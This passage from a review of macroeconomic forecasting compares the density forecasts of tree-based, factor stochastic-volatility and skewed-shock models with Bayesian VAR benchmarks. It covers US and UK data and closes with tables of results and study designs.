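The real-data gains are harder to interpret because both models have constant variances. Clark and colleagues justify this by citing earlier evidence that tree models forecast almost as well without stochastic volatility. That supports leaving it out of the tree model, but a linear benchmark may still need it. The largest gain for a single variable, more than 30 per cent on the CRPS, was for the funds rate in 2008–19, when the rate spent years near zero. Yet the estimated nonlinear factors hardly affect interest rates. A second benchmark with stochastic volatility would show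 how much of the gain remains.

*Minnesota BART* (Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a small Minnesota BVAR with stochastic volatility as a benchmark. Its own model has 22 US series and 13 lags, and replaces the linear part entirely with trees. The standard BART prior is equally likely to split on any variable at any lag. Following the Minnesota prior, the paper's version makes trees less likely to split on distant lags or on variables other than the one being forecast.

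One study of Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) scores forecasts for the last 56 quarters of a revised data set that ends in 2019, and reports log scores only in charts. For growth, the Minnesota version of BART gave the best densities even though its point forecasts were relatively weak. For the funds rate, a version that selects only a few predictors had the best densities at every horizon but worse point forecasts than the BVAR. For inflation, the standard BART prior with stochastic volatility did best beyond the first horizon. On the joint score, the new priors consistently beat the standard one.

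The benchmark gives a fairer comparison on variances than Clark and colleagues' benchmark does, but it has far fewer variables than the tree model. The tree model's better scores could therefore come from the trees or from the extra variables. Comparing it with a 22-variable linear BVAR with stochastic volatility would separate the two effects.

### Factor stochastic volatility

Hiraki and colleagues compare their model with a BVAR that has a Minnesota prior, stochastic volatility and the same 20 variables. Their model has three common factors whose variances also change over time. The factors correspond roughly to real activity, prices and monetary conditions. The paper uses revised data, and its first forecasts start from a sample that ends in 1999.

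The charts in the paper's main text show cumulative log scores for eight variables. In 2008–09, most versions of the factor model at first fell behind the BVAR, then overtook it within a few quarters for most of these variables. The choice of variables somewhat favours the factor model, since three of the eight are interest-rate spreads that the paper singles out for notable gains.

The squared errors of the point forecasts cover all 20 variables and show where the BVAR kept its lead. The table gives the percentage by which the one-quarter-ahead squared error of the version with persistent factors was lower than the BVAR's. "Normal" means the quarters since 2000 outside the two crises.

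| Variable | Normal | 2008–09 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | +6 | −14 | −12 |
| Unemployment | −12 | −5 | −14 |
| Consumer price inflation | −8 | +6 | +30 |
| Funds rate | −36 | +52 | +46 |
| Three-month Treasury rate minus funds rate | +36 | +70 | +82 |

The BVAR forecast unemployment better throughout and the funds rate better in normal times. The factor model did best when monetary policy changed abruptly, especially for the interest-rate spread. Without persistence in its factors, the model did worse in 2008–09, and its squared error for growth was more than twice the BVAR's. Each crisis covers only eight quarters, so these results may depend on one or two forecasts.

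### Skewed shocks

Ferreira and colleagues use a model with changing skewness, so it can give more probability to a large fall in output than to a large rise. Their three-variable models cover output, inflation and a corporate bond spread for the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers use revised data and compare the full model with a BVAR that has stochastic volatility but no skewness.

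The paper's log score differences seem to be in hundredths of a log unit. It gives them as percentages, and the lead for US inflation one quarter ahead is 92.8. A lead of 0.93 log units per quarter is large but possible, whereas 92.8 log units would not be. The cumulative totals quoted earlier for the tail-weighted scores are on the same scale, so the deficit of 4,577 for US output is about 46 log units.

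On the ordinary log score, the full model beats the BVAR without skewness for US inflation at every horizon, by 0.93 one quarter ahead and 0.49 two years ahead. A lead of 0.93 means that the full model's density at the outcome was typically about 2.5 times the BVAR's. This may be partly because the benchmark is weak, since the BVAR's densities were generally more dispersed than the full model's. For output, the full model leads by 0.43 one quarter ahead but trails by 1.50 two quarters ahead, and the pandemic quarters probably account for most of both figures.

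For US inflation, the full model, which lets volatility and skewness affect the economy, has an ordinary log score 0.05 to 0.08 lower at every horizon than the restricted version without these effects. Its tail-weighted CRPS is 3 to 14 per cent better, so the effects may improve the tails of the density while making the rest slightly worse.

The UK results are more favourable on point forecasts. Typical errors were smaller than those of the BVAR without skewness, by 8 to 15 per cent for output and 2 to 7 per cent for inflation.

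### The designs side by side

| Study | Data | Benchmark BVAR | Density score | Main gain over the benchmark | Where the BVAR held its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 4 US series, real-time, 1985–2008 | Minnesota prior, constant variances | Joint log score, normal formula | 0.63 log units per quarter, one quarter ahead | Against autoregressions, a year or more ahead |
| Clark and colleagues | 22 US series, revised, 2002–23 | Horseshoe prior, constant variances | Energy score and CRPS | 1% one quarter ahead, 11% one year ahead | One quarter ahead, 2020–23 |
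| Lima and colleagues | 22 US series, revised, 56 quarters to 2019 | Small, Minnesota prior, stochastic volatility | Log score, in charts | Better densities for growth and the funds rate | Funds rate point forecasts, against the sparse trees |
| Hiraki and colleagues | 20 US series, revised, 2000–24 | 20 variables, Minnesota prior, stochastic volatility | Log score, in charts | Interest-rate spreads in all periods | Unemployment throughout, funds rate in normal times |
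| Ferreira and colleagues | 3 series each for the US and UK, revised, 1975–2023 | 3 variables, stochastic volatility, no skewness | Log score and CRPS, with and without tail weights | 0.93 log units per quarter for US inflation | Tail-weighted log score for output in the pandemic |

The gains in the table cannot be compared with one another because the scores, variables and benchmarks all differ. The table omits MACROCAST, the pretrained model described earlier, because its developers compared only its median forecasts with a BVAR's.

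Only Clark's study uses real-time vintages. Pfarrhofer found that, for US data, using them changed the ranking of models mainly one quarter ahead, during and just after the Great Recession. The nonlinear and factor models made some of their largest gains in those quarters, so those quarters are the first worth rerunning on archived vintages.
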